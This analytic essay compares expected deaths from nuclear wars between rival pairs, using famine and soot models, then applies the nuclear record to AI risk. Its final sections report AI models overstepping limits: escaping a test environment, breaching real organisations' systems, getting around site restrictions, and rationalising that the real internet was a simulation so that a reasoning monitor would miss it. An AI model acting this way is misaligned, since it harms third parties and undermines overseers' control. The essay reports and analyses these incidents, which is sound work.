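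Deaths rise more slowly than the number of weapons because the later targets are smaller cities, and more slowly than yield because a bigger explosion reaches into thinly populated suburbs. The two countries could not fight the larger war today, because Pakistan would have to explode 210 warheads, more than it has. But Toon and colleagues did not count deaths from fallout, which they think could kill more people than the explosions if some weapons burst at ground level. Even the smaller war would far exceed the 10-million threshold for a catastrophe. At its average of 270,000 deaths per bomb, fewer than 40 bombs would reach that threshold.

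A Korean war might stay below that threshold. In 38 North's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017), North Korea fires 25 warheads at the two cities, and 20, 50 or 80 percent of them explode. The blasts kill 400,000 to 2 million people at the 15 to 25 kiloton yields North Korea was then thought to have, and 1.3 to 3.8 million at possible thermonuclear yields of up to 250 kilotons. RECNA's *Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use in Northeast Asia* (2023), from a research centre at Nagasaki University, also includes deaths from firestorms and fallout. In one of its cases, the United States uses nuclear weapons first, North Korea and China respond, and a total of 18 weapons of 8 to 300 kilotons explode. The centre's highest toll for a nuclear war between the United States and North Korea is 2.1 million, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Up to 2.1 Million Deaths*.

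Scaling up 38 North's highest estimate to North Korea's present arsenal of about 60 warheads gives about 9 million deaths. That is probably too high, because the extra warheads would hit smaller cities or the same two cities again. But 38 North did not count deaths from American retaliation, which could take the total past 10 million.

*Plan A* (Glaser 2022), from Princeton University's SGS, simulates a war between Russia and NATO. It begins with a Russian nuclear warning shot and a single NATO strike in reply. Russia then fires 300 warheads at NATO bases and troops, and NATO fires about 180 back. NATO next fires 600 at Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia launches its missiles on warning. Finally, each side hits the other's 30 largest cities with 5 to 10 warheads each. The simulated war kills 34.1 million people and injures 57.4 million, and the attacks on cities cause 93 percent of these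 casualties. The simulation uses the yields of weapons now deployed, and its death toll includes only acute deaths from the explosions.

On these figures, a superpower war could kill fewer people directly than the larger South Asian war, because the Princeton simulation includes strikes on only 60 cities and South Asian cities are unusually crowded. A superpower war with more urban targets would kill far more people. By one estimate, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons used against the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan would kill 360 million.

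### From soot to famine

The best-known estimate of famine deaths is by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues, who published it in *Nature Food* in 2022. Their team includes Toon and Alan Robock, and it takes the disputed high estimates of soot as its starting point. The calculation has four steps:

1. A climate model converts an amount of soot into changes in temperature, rainfall and sunlight around the world.
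2. A crop model estimates the resulting yields of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans, and a fishery model estimates the catch at sea. Xia and colleagues assume that other crops decline by the average of those four.
3. They convert the harvests into the calories available in each country, assuming that international food trade has stopped.
4. By the second year, people have eaten all the stored food. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else starves.

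With 5 Tg of soot, the four crops provide 7 percent fewer calories on average over the first five years. The loss reaches 50 percent with 47 Tg and about 90 percent with 150 Tg.

| Soot | War | Warheads on urban targets | Direct deaths | Famine deaths by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
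| 27 Tg | India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 Tg | US, Russia and others | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

The famine figures assume that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. They are based on the 2010 population of the countries studied, 6.7 billion.

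News reports often quote this study's estimates of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The first estimate comes from the 37 and 47 Tg cases, and the second from the 150 Tg case. The 47 Tg war would need more warheads than India and Pakistan have. For the 100-bomb war at the centre of the climate dispute, the estimate is 255 million deaths from famine.

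### What the famine figures assume

Most of those 255 million deaths come from the end of trade, not from the cold. In the 5 Tg case, the world has 13.5 percent more food calories than in 2010, because people eat grain that would have gone to livestock, and this more than makes up for the smaller harvest. The United States has 71 percent more. People starve because none of this food crosses a border. By the same method, stopping trade without a war would leave about 5 percent of the world's population, or 350 million people, without enough food if farmers went on feeding their animals as usual.

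Assuming a complete halt to exports after a 7 percent loss seems too pessimistic, although governments do restrict exports when food is short, as several did in the rice crisis of 2007–08. In 2020, Jägermeyr and colleagues ran six crop models on the 5 Tg case and allowed trade to continue. They found that trade and reserves would absorb most of the loss in the first year, but that by the fifth year supplies of maize and wheat would be more than 20 percent lower in 71 countries with a combined 1.3 billion people. Shortages of that size could cause severe hunger among the poor without killing hundreds of millions.

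The assumption becomes more realistic with more soot, because the main exporters would have little to sell. At 37 Tg, the United States would have 60 percent less food than in 2010, even after diverting half its animal feed to people. In a 2025 trade model by Jehn and colleagues, most countries would then lose 50 to 100 percent of their imports of the four main crops.

Sharing would also help less in a larger war. Xia and colleagues calculate that the world could feed everyone at up to 47 Tg if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food equally between countries. At 150 Tg, with half the feed diverted to people, food would average about 660 kilocalories per person a day, roughly a third of what people need. Perfect sharing could keep perhaps 2.3 billion people alive, but more than 4 billion would starve.

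Other simplifications make the estimates too low. Xia and colleagues leave out fuel and fertiliser shortages and radioactive contamination. Jehn's (2026) submission to the UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, cites a study estimating that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other farm inputs could cut production by up to 70 percent, which would partly add to the losses from cold. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures to spread through food, water and power systems far from the fighting.

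The crop estimates have held up fairly well. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025), using a different crop model, finds that maize production would fall by 7 percent at 5 Tg and by 80 percent at 150 Tg, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Ultraviolet light, which Xia and colleagues left out, could reduce production by another 7 percent, and its damage would peak six to eight years after the war. But both studies start from similar climate simulations, and nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Jehn reports that researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, are growing plants under such light to see how they respond.

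### How far people could adapt

Farmers would change what they planted and where as their harvests failed. Switching to faster-ripening maize varieties would raise production by about 10 percent over the recovery period, according to *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, though there might not be enough seed. Planting hardier crops where it had become too cold for the usual ones could save more.

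ALLFED and others also study "resilient foods", which need little sunlight or tolerate the cold. Examples are seaweed, crops in simple greenhouses, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria fed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether such foods could provide a balanced diet in the 150 Tg case. Jehn cites a 2024 study by Rivers and colleagues in which continued trade and fast, large-scale adaptation prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths.

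The main obstacle is time. The world stores enough food for about nine months, while *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that bacterial protein would take 2.5 to 4.5 years to meet all the world's protein needs. Rationing, eating animal feed and quicker options such as seaweed would have to fill the gap. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that the United States could probably build enough food factories before its reserves ran out, even if it lost all its farming without warning. But this is a best case, because the study chose the United States as one of the best-prepared countries. After a war with Russia, many of the factories and power stations needed for the work would be destroyed.

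Adaptation could therefore prevent most of the famine after a small regional war, when rich countries would still have intact industry and spare grain. After a superpower war, the countries best able to build new food systems would be the ones under attack. Jehn, who wrote the submission with help from ALLFED, thinks humanity would be physically and technologically able to produce enough food, but that nobody has clear ideas for how to keep trade and cooperation going. Without trade and cooperation, billions of deaths remain plausible at 150 Tg.

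### How much deadlier a superpower war would be

The table compares combined direct and famine deaths in the 4,400-warhead war and two of the South Asian wars. The middle row shows the totals with a tenth of the soot. It is based on the 16 Tg famine figure for the superpower war and on the assumption that the 100-bomb war would cause no famine. The range for the 250-warhead war runs from no famine to the 5 Tg famine.

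| Soot | Superpower war | 100 bombs of 15 kt | Ratio | 250 warheads of 100 kt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No severe cooling | 360 million | 27 million | 13 | 127 million | 2.8 |
| A tenth of Xia's amounts | 1.3 billion | 27 million | 48 | 127–382 million | 3–10 |
| Xia's amounts | 5.7 billion | 282 million | 20 | 2.2 billion | 2.6 |

With severe cooling, the ratio of deaths from a superpower war to deaths from the 100-bomb regional war rises from 13 to 20, because the regional war's 5 Tg of soot would spoil a small part of the world's harvest and the superpower war's 150 Tg would destroy most of it. The ratio for the larger regional war hardly changes, because that war would already starve almost a third of humanity and the world's population limits how many more a superpower war could starve.

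The gap is widest in the middle row, where a superpower war would cause a global famine and a small regional war would not. Deaths stay low while spare grain and trade can make up for the lost harvest, rise steeply once they can't, and level off when most people are dead. If the sceptics are partly right about soot, the gap between a superpower war and a regional one is larger than Xia's figures show.

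The ratio of deaths without cooling depends mainly on how many cities the superpowers attack. If the superpower war killed 34 million people, as in the Princeton simulation, it would be only 1.3 times as deadly as the 100-bomb war, and the 250-warhead war would be nearly four times as deadly as the superpower war. But even the war in that simulation might cause a famine. In the 150 Tg case, each warhead produces about 0.034 Tg of soot, so at that rate the 300 to 600 warheads that hit cities in the simulation would produce 10 to 20 Tg. The true amount would probably be lower, because several warheads would hit the same city.

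### Could either war end humanity?

In the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, there is still enough food for about 1.4 billion people in the second year. Australia does best because its wheat harvest stays the same or falls only slightly. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* studies how New Zealand could feed itself on hardy crops if all its trade ended. Both countries might struggle to replace imported fuel and medicines, and to cope with refugees, but these problems are unlikely to kill everyone.

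*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Toon is more pessimistic in an October 2026 lecture, which CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) summarizes as saying that famine and social breakdown could kill nearly everyone on Earth. The summary compares the effects to those of the asteroid that wiped out about 75 percent of known species 66 million years ago, but describes the asteroid's effects as more extreme.

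A war between India and Pakistan does not threaten human survival on any of these estimates. A superpower war probably does not either, since extinction would require every surviving group to die out, including those in the far south with working farms. But a superpower war could destroy industrial society across much of the Northern Hemisphere. It is much harder to predict whether the survivors could recover, because most climate simulations stop after 15 to 20 years and there is little modern research on what would happen to ecosystems.

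## Combining likelihood with deaths

Experts spread the chance of a nuclear catastrophe fairly evenly over five rival pairs, but a war between Russia and NATO could kill many times as many people as one between India and Pakistan. Multiplying probability by deaths puts the pairs on one scale. If pair *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and its war would kill *d*ᵢ people, then:

share of pair *i* = *p*ᵢ*d*ᵢ ÷ (*p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*d*ₙ)

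For example, the experts' median forecast amounts to a 0.24 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. If a war between Russia and NATO accounts for a quarter of that chance and would kill 360 million people directly, the expected toll is 0.0024 × 0.25 × 360 million, or about 216,000 deaths a year. If a war between India and Pakistan accounts for 15 percent and would kill 27 million, the expected toll is about 10,000 deaths a year. These are averages over many possible futures, and in nearly all years the actual toll would be zero.

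The overall probability of a catastrophe cancels out when the shares are calculated. Experts think a catastrophe is about five times as likely as superforecasters do, but this doesn't affect the comparison if both groups divide the risk between the pairs in the same way.

### A worked example

The probabilities below are rounded figures based on the survey by Williams and colleagues. The median expert gave Russia and NATO 20 percent of the risk (25 among specialists in that pair), Korea 20 (28 among specialists), India and Pakistan 15, and China and the United States 10 (15 among specialists). The example uses 25, 20, 15 and 15 for these pairs, in that order, assumes 15 for Israel and Iran, and leaves out the remaining 10 percent, which covers other causes. The calculation strictly needs averages instead of medians, but the survey's averages followed a similar pattern.

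The death tolls come from the studies of direct deaths and famine, with some stand-ins:

- Russia and NATO fight the 4,400-warhead war.
- The United States and China fight a war with 500 warheads of 100 kilotons, which researchers modelled for South Asia. Xia, Robock and colleagues, in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, point out that soot spreads around the world, so their famine results apply whichever countries fight. The direct toll carries over less well, because the cities differ.
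- India and Pakistan fight the war with 100 small bombs.
- Wars in Korea and between Israel and Iran each kill 10 million people directly, the least that counts as a catastrophe in the survey. With much soot, each also causes three-fifths of the famine deaths from the 100-bomb war, as if about 60 bombs had hit cities.

"Much soot" means the amounts in the famine study, and "little soot" means a tenth of them. The percentages in brackets are each pair's share of expected deaths. The results are an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk.

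| Rival pair | Probability weight | Direct deaths only | Little soot | Much soot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25 | 360 million (74%) | 1.3 billion (82%) | 5.7 billion (74%) |
| United States and China | 15 | 164 million (20%) | 420 million (16%) | 2.7 billion (21%) |
| India and Pakistan | 15 | 27 million (3%) | 27 million (1%) | 280 million (2%) |
| Korean Peninsula | 20 | 10 million (2%) | 10 million (0.5%) | 160 million (2%) |
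| Israel and Iran | 15 | 10 million (1%) | 10 million (0.4%) | 160 million (1%) |

The two pairs of major powers account for 44 percent of the probability but 94 to 98 percent of the expected deaths. Different assumptions about nuclear winter change the number of expected deaths enormously but hardly affect this split. A larger war between India and Pakistan would affect it more. If they fought with 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each, which is beyond their present arsenals, their share of expected deaths would rise to between 13 and 15 percent.

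The weakest assumption is that every catastrophe between major powers is an all-out war. In Princeton's simulation, a war between Russia and NATO kills 34 million people directly. If both major-power wars killed that many and nobody starved, they would account for 64 percent of expected deaths. If India and Pakistan also fought the 250-warhead war, the major powers' share would fall to 38 percent, and South Asia's would exceed half. New nuclear states can therefore account for more expected deaths than the major powers, but only if the major powers limit their wars, India and Pakistan do not, and smoke causes little famine.

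Earlier forecasts suggest that experts do not expect much restraint. In 2022 a small group of them gave a yearly chance of 0.12 percent to a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. That is half the chance that the 2024 experts gave to a war that kills 10 million. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but it suggests that about half of all nuclear catastrophes would be on the larger scale.

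### Where to set the threshold

The view that new nuclear states are the main danger has the most support when risk is measured by counting any use of a nuclear weapon. This measure treats a single small warhead on a battlefield the same as the destruction of a continent, so a large arsenal makes no difference, while frequent crises between neighbours matter a great deal. Several participants in Williams and colleagues' survey who thought a catastrophe very unlikely still considered an exchange of low-yield weapons more plausible. They and others named Pakistan and India, a desperate North Korea, and an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites.

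They also named Russia's war in Ukraine. A Russian nuclear strike there would count as a superpower's use of nuclear weapons but would not fall under any of the five pairs, since Ukraine is not in NATO. In Rethink Priorities' estimates, the United States and Russia account for about a third of the yearly chance of any nuclear war. The other two-thirds include wars involving China, so the newcomers' lead is not certain even at this threshold.

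At 10 million deaths, the result is close to a tie. In the example, the two major-power pairs have 44 percent of the probability and the other pairs have 56 percent. That lead depends on counting Korea as a newcomer's risk, and small changes in the forecasts would also reverse it.

A threshold of one billion deaths favours the opposite conclusion, because very few wars could reach it:

- Direct deaths alone would not be enough in any of the modelled wars.
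- With little soot, only the war between Russia and NATO would pass it.
- With much soot, a war between the United States and China would pass it too. India and Pakistan would fall just short with 250 warheads of 15 kilotons, at about 980 million deaths, and they would need larger weapons to go beyond it.

Someone who cares mainly about keeping the taboo on nuclear use has good reason to choose the lowest threshold, while someone worried about the survival of industrial society should choose the highest. Using expected deaths requires no threshold, but it counts every death equally and so gives no extra weight to the loss of a whole civilisation. Adding that weight would raise the superpowers' share further.

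### Whose risk are Korea and Israel–Iran?

The next table classifies Russia–NATO and US–China as superpower risks and India–Pakistan as a proliferator risk throughout. It classifies Korea and Israel–Iran in three different ways. The last column gives the range across the three soot cases.

| Korea and Israel–Iran count as | Superpowers' share of catastrophes | Superpowers' share of expected deaths |
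|---|---|---|
| Proliferator risks | 44% | 94–98% |
| Half each | 64% | 95–99% |
| Superpower risks | 83% | 97–99% |

The superpowers' share of catastrophes can rise from less than half to five-sixths depending only on who is held responsible for the disputed wars. That choice barely changes their share of expected deaths, because the disputed wars are small compared with the largest ones.

An even split is reasonable for Korea, where each side gives the other a reason to fire early. Israel and Iran, however, are both proliferators, and Israel could use nuclear weapons without American help. The United States is partly responsible for that risk because it has bombed Iran twice, but probably not for half of it. If only Korea is split, the superpowers account for 56 percent of catastrophes, a lead too small to mean much.

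China's classification matters more for expected deaths. If China counts as a newcomer, as it was in 1964, and the whole US–China risk is attributed to proliferation, the superpowers' share of expected deaths falls to 74–82 percent. That attribution is extreme, because most of the warheads in such a war could be American.

### Three periods

From 1950 to 1990 the superpowers carried nearly all of the risk on any measure. The main exceptions were the Soviet-Chinese crisis of 1969, in which a superpower took part, and Israel's wars, over which a superpower went on nuclear alert. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* forecast a 0.35 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war in 2022 and judged this similar to the yearly risk in the Cold War. If such a war killed 360 million people directly, that rate implies about 1.3 million expected deaths a year. Expected deaths were probably higher for much of the period,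 since the arsenals were several times larger than today's.

The case for worrying about new nuclear states is strongest for the years from 1991 to 2021. In Baum and colleagues' list, incidents between the superpowers fell from about 0.63 per year before the Soviet Union broke up to 0.15 per year afterwards. If the risk of war fell in proportion, it dropped to about 0.09 percent per year. India and Pakistan had five armed crises in the same 31 years. If each crisis had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, their yearly risk was 0.16 percent, nearly twice the superpowers'.

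Even then, the superpowers accounted for about 310,000 expected direct deaths a year, compared with 44,000 for India and Pakistan in the 100-bomb war. The two figures would be equal if each South Asian crisis had carried a 7 percent chance of such a war. A chance that high is consistent with the record, but hard to believe given the restraint both governments showed. The comparison for the whole period since 1945 depends less on that chance, because the Cold War was longer and far more dangerous. On these figures, the superpowers account for about 98 percent of the expected direct deaths from 1950 to 2021.

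The current superpower risk is harder to estimate. The 2022 forecast puts it back at its Cold War level, while the 2024 survey implies a probability of only about 0.06 percent a year for a catastrophe between Russia and NATO. The 2022 forecast was made in the early months of the war in Ukraine, when fear of escalation was high, and the two groups of forecasters answered different questions. On either estimate, the superpowers' lead in likelihood over India and Pakistan is smaller than it was in the Cold War and may have disappeared.

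### China as a third large force

Globeistan's *How to avoid nuclear war in an era of AI and misinformation* contrasts the Cold War build-up between two fairly matched superpowers with the emergence of China as a third. With three large forces, there are three pairs instead of one: the United States with Russia, the United States with China, and Russia with China, which the survey did not include.

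The likelihood of a US–China war is already comparable to that of a US–Russia war. The forecast by Hu and colleagues works out at about 0.26 percent a year, compared with Rethink Priorities' 0.38 percent for the United States and Russia. Both cover exchanges of any size.

China's build-up changes the number of deaths in such a war less than one might expect, because the United States could already have killed hundreds of millions of Chinese people when China had only a few dozen warheads. The new Chinese missiles mainly raise the number of Americans who would die and the amount of soot from American cities. They also make China's force harder to destroy in a first strike, but if China puts many of them on high alert, it will face the same danger of false alarms as the older superpowers.

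In the worked example, removing the US–China pair roughly represents a world with two large nuclear forces. Russia–NATO conflict then accounts for 92 percent of expected direct deaths, compared with 74 percent when the pair is included. The major powers' combined share is almost the same in both cases, so China's rise shifts some of the share of the risk from the US–Russian rivalry to the US–China rivalry rather than to the small arsenals.

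### Can anyone multiply numbers this uncertain?

Scouras notes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a more hopeful view of long-range forecasting with that of sceptics, who hold that small errors compound over time until prediction becomes impossible. Multiplying an estimate of likelihood by an equally doubtful death toll could make the result look more precise than it is.

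This is a strong objection to quoting a figure such as 216,000 deaths a year, but a weaker one to comparing pairs, because an error that changes every pair's figure by the same factor cancels out. If every death toll in the example were ten times too high, the shares would be the same. They would change only if the error were proportionally larger for some pairs than for others.

The table below makes the major-power risk ten times smaller relative to the others, through an error in either the probabilities or the deaths.

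| Comparison of expected deaths | Ratio in the example | Ratio after a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|
| Russia–NATO against India–Pakistan (100 bombs) | 22–80 | 2.2–8 |
| Russia–NATO against India–Pakistan (250 large warheads) | 4–6 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Both major-power pairs against the other three (100 bombs) | 15–51 | 1.5–5 |
| Russia–NATO against US–China | 3.5–5 | 0.35–0.5 |

With today's arsenals, the major powers account for most of the expected deaths even if the estimate of either likelihood or deaths is wrong by a factor of ten. This conclusion fails if both estimates are wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction. It also fails after a single tenfold error if India and Pakistan can fight the larger war, so further growth in their arsenals would weaken it. The order of the two major-power pairs is unreliable. So is any claim about which group is more likely to cause a catastrophe, because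 an error of much less than a factor of two could reverse that ranking.

The claim that only large arsenals could kill a billion people depends on the climate models, not on the probabilities. A tenfold error in the soot estimates would leave the superpowers as the only states close to that number.

Uncertainty about a probability is also no reason to ignore it. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a superpower war is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent. Their estimate of expected deaths should use the average, about 0.5 percent, which is about half the high figure and 50 times the low one. Uncertainty about the chance of the largest war can therefore increase its share of total expected deaths.

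A harder problem is that likelihood and deaths affect each other. Smaller warheads would kill fewer people, but leaders might be readier to use them. Fear of a nuclear winter might make leaders more careful, so the deadliest wars could also be the least likely. Scouras argues that researchers often do not know whether a measure such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the overall risk.

Effort may not do the most good where the risk is largest. Williams and colleagues asked experts to imagine a non-profit group with $500 million to promote a policy. The median expert gave the group a 13.5 percent chance of getting India and Pakistan to agree formally to keep their land-based warheads separate from their missiles, but only a 2.5 percent chance of getting Russia to give up launch on warning. Few experts answered either question, but if their estimates are right, the risk from India and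 Pakistan may be easier to reduce, even though it is smaller.

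## What the nuclear record would imply for AI

People who write about AI policy often look to nuclear history for guidance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that do so. Many borrow a particular institution, such as an inspection agency like the IAEA. Using the nuclear record to locate the catastrophic risk from AI takes a longer argument:

1. Since 1945, most of the expected deaths from nuclear war have come from the superpowers.
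2. The superpowers were so dangerous because they had the most weapons, very little time to decide, complex warning systems and the sharpest rivalry.
3. A few states and firms hold most AI capability, and they work under similar conditions.
4. Those conditions make the holder of a powerful AI model dangerous, as they did the holder of a large arsenal.
5. Most of the expected harm from AI catastrophes therefore comes from the leading states and firms.

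The first three steps are empirical. The evidence for the superpowers' share of expected deaths is fairly good, though it relies on forecasts and simulated wars. Their size clearly contributed to that share, while the effect of the other three conditions is harder to measure. Step 4 is an analogy that nobody can test yet, because AI has not caused a catastrophe.

The conclusion also applies only to expected harm. Superpowers and new nuclear states account for nearly the same chance of a war that kills 10 million people, so anyone who counts catastrophes instead of deaths learns little from the nuclear record about where to look for catastrophic risk in AI.

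### Who holds the capability

Training and running advanced AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so computing power is a rough measure of capability. In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

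China is the main challenger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, a SpaceX site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2026, which implies about 1.2 million for the SpaceX site. The largest data centre two years earlier, a Google site, had about 80,000, so Horinger is two years behind on this measure.

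The gap in computing power may widen. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. China's Horinger site should reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, but if the record keeps doubling at that pace, this will be only 2 to 3 percent of the largest site's computing power. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but China is also short of chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

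The gap between the leading models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models and do not release the weights of their best ones. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. By Epoch AI's measure, the top open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the leaders in general capability since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

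Computing power is about as concentrated as nuclear warheads, so step 3 holds for hardware. The step is much weaker for models, because anyone with enough chips can do by the end of 2026 what only the leading firms' models could do that spring. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and Britain tested its first after seven.

### Scale

In the worked example of nuclear risk, the major powers accounted for most of the expected deaths only because their wars were so large. Scale is therefore the most important of the four conditions, and the argument about AI depends heavily on whether scale has a counterpart in AI.

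The closest one is a model's capability combined with the number of copies its owner can run at once. Computing power contributes to both. With the same model, the owner of the largest data centre could run about 14 times as many copies as Huawei could at Horinger. A leading firm also has its newest model to itself for months, so if a model became capable of causing a catastrophe on its own, the danger would appear first at such a firm.

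A warhead's yield gives a rough idea of how many people it could kill, but nobody has a similar figure for a data centre. Some harms, such as a firm losing control of thousands of AI agents, would probably grow with computing power. Others might need only one copy of a capable enough model and one person who wanted to misuse it. The nuclear comparison loses its strongest support for harms of this second kind.

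### Speed of decision

American and Soviet leaders would have had minutes to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack was real. The nearest equivalent in AI is an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) working faster than people can check its actions.

In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Each test run lasted about 10 to 34 hours without human input. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August at the earliest. The officers on watch at NORAD had almost no time to intervene, whereas these tests left plenty of time but had nobody watching.

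There is more hope of solving this problem than the nuclear one, because monitoring can improve, while missile flight times are fixed. Anthropic has since built monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But if agents become fast enough to do serious damage within minutes, only another machine will be able to stop them, and the people in charge will have to trust it.

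### Complex systems

The incidents at leading firms fit Perrow's theory of accidents fairly well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

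All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises that tested hacking skills. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Each decision made sense by itself, but together they let a model attack real organisations. The models treated the real internet as a simulation, the reverse of the mistake at NORAD in 1979, when officers saw a simulated attack on displays meant for real ones.

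Anthropic at first thought that the models had simply been misled. It later concluded that some had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst case because it would have accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Sagan made a similar point about nuclear safety devices.

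A faulty set-up cannot explain every case in which an AI model acts outside a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Milder cases have occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, lists four kinds:

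- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

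None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. They are evidence that the firms with the most capable models do not fully control them, as the argument from nuclear history would predict. But they are poor evidence that leading firms have more accidents than others, because most of the details come from Anthropic, which chose to look for incidents and publish them. A less open developer could have a worse record that nobody knows about. Lists of nuclear false alarms are biased towards the United States for the same reason.

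### Rivalry

Hatz finds that scholars generally avoid calling the competition over AI an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. They often call it a technology race instead. A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, combines the security fears of a nuclear arms race with the reward for winning a patent race. In the model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investment in safety can increase the risk because competitors may respond by deploying less mature systems sooner.

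If that model is right, the danger of the race between the United States and China depends on whether one measures chips, where the two are far apart, or models, where they are only months apart. The closest race may be among the American companies. By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some training and releases and had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither was stopping. These companies at least answer to the same government, which could impose limits on all of them, whereas no one could impose limits on both Washington and Moscow.

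### The theft from Binance

North Korea is a small nuclear state and is not among the leaders in AI, so it is a useful test of how much AI adds to the danger from weaker actors. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it.

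AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives Binance's own account of the attack. The hackers got into an engineer's computer in June through a tampered software tool. In September they tricked a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, into downloading malicious code after a fake interview. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more machines. Nine days later they emptied the first five accounts in four minutes.

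Observers disagree about how much AI helped the hackers. In *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, Ingham (2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, thinks AI is aiding attackers. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft but infers from its speed that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods. That inference is weak, because ordinary software can also move money quickly. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic, thinks the hackers laundered the money with automated tools under human supervision, probably without an AI agent.

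Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the victim's AI was the new element in the attack and that no other step required a model. Segal sells protection against this kind of attack, but his explanation fits Binance's account. It suggests that a company's own AI tools can give attackers a new way in, but it does not show that the spread of AI models made North Korea much more dangerous.

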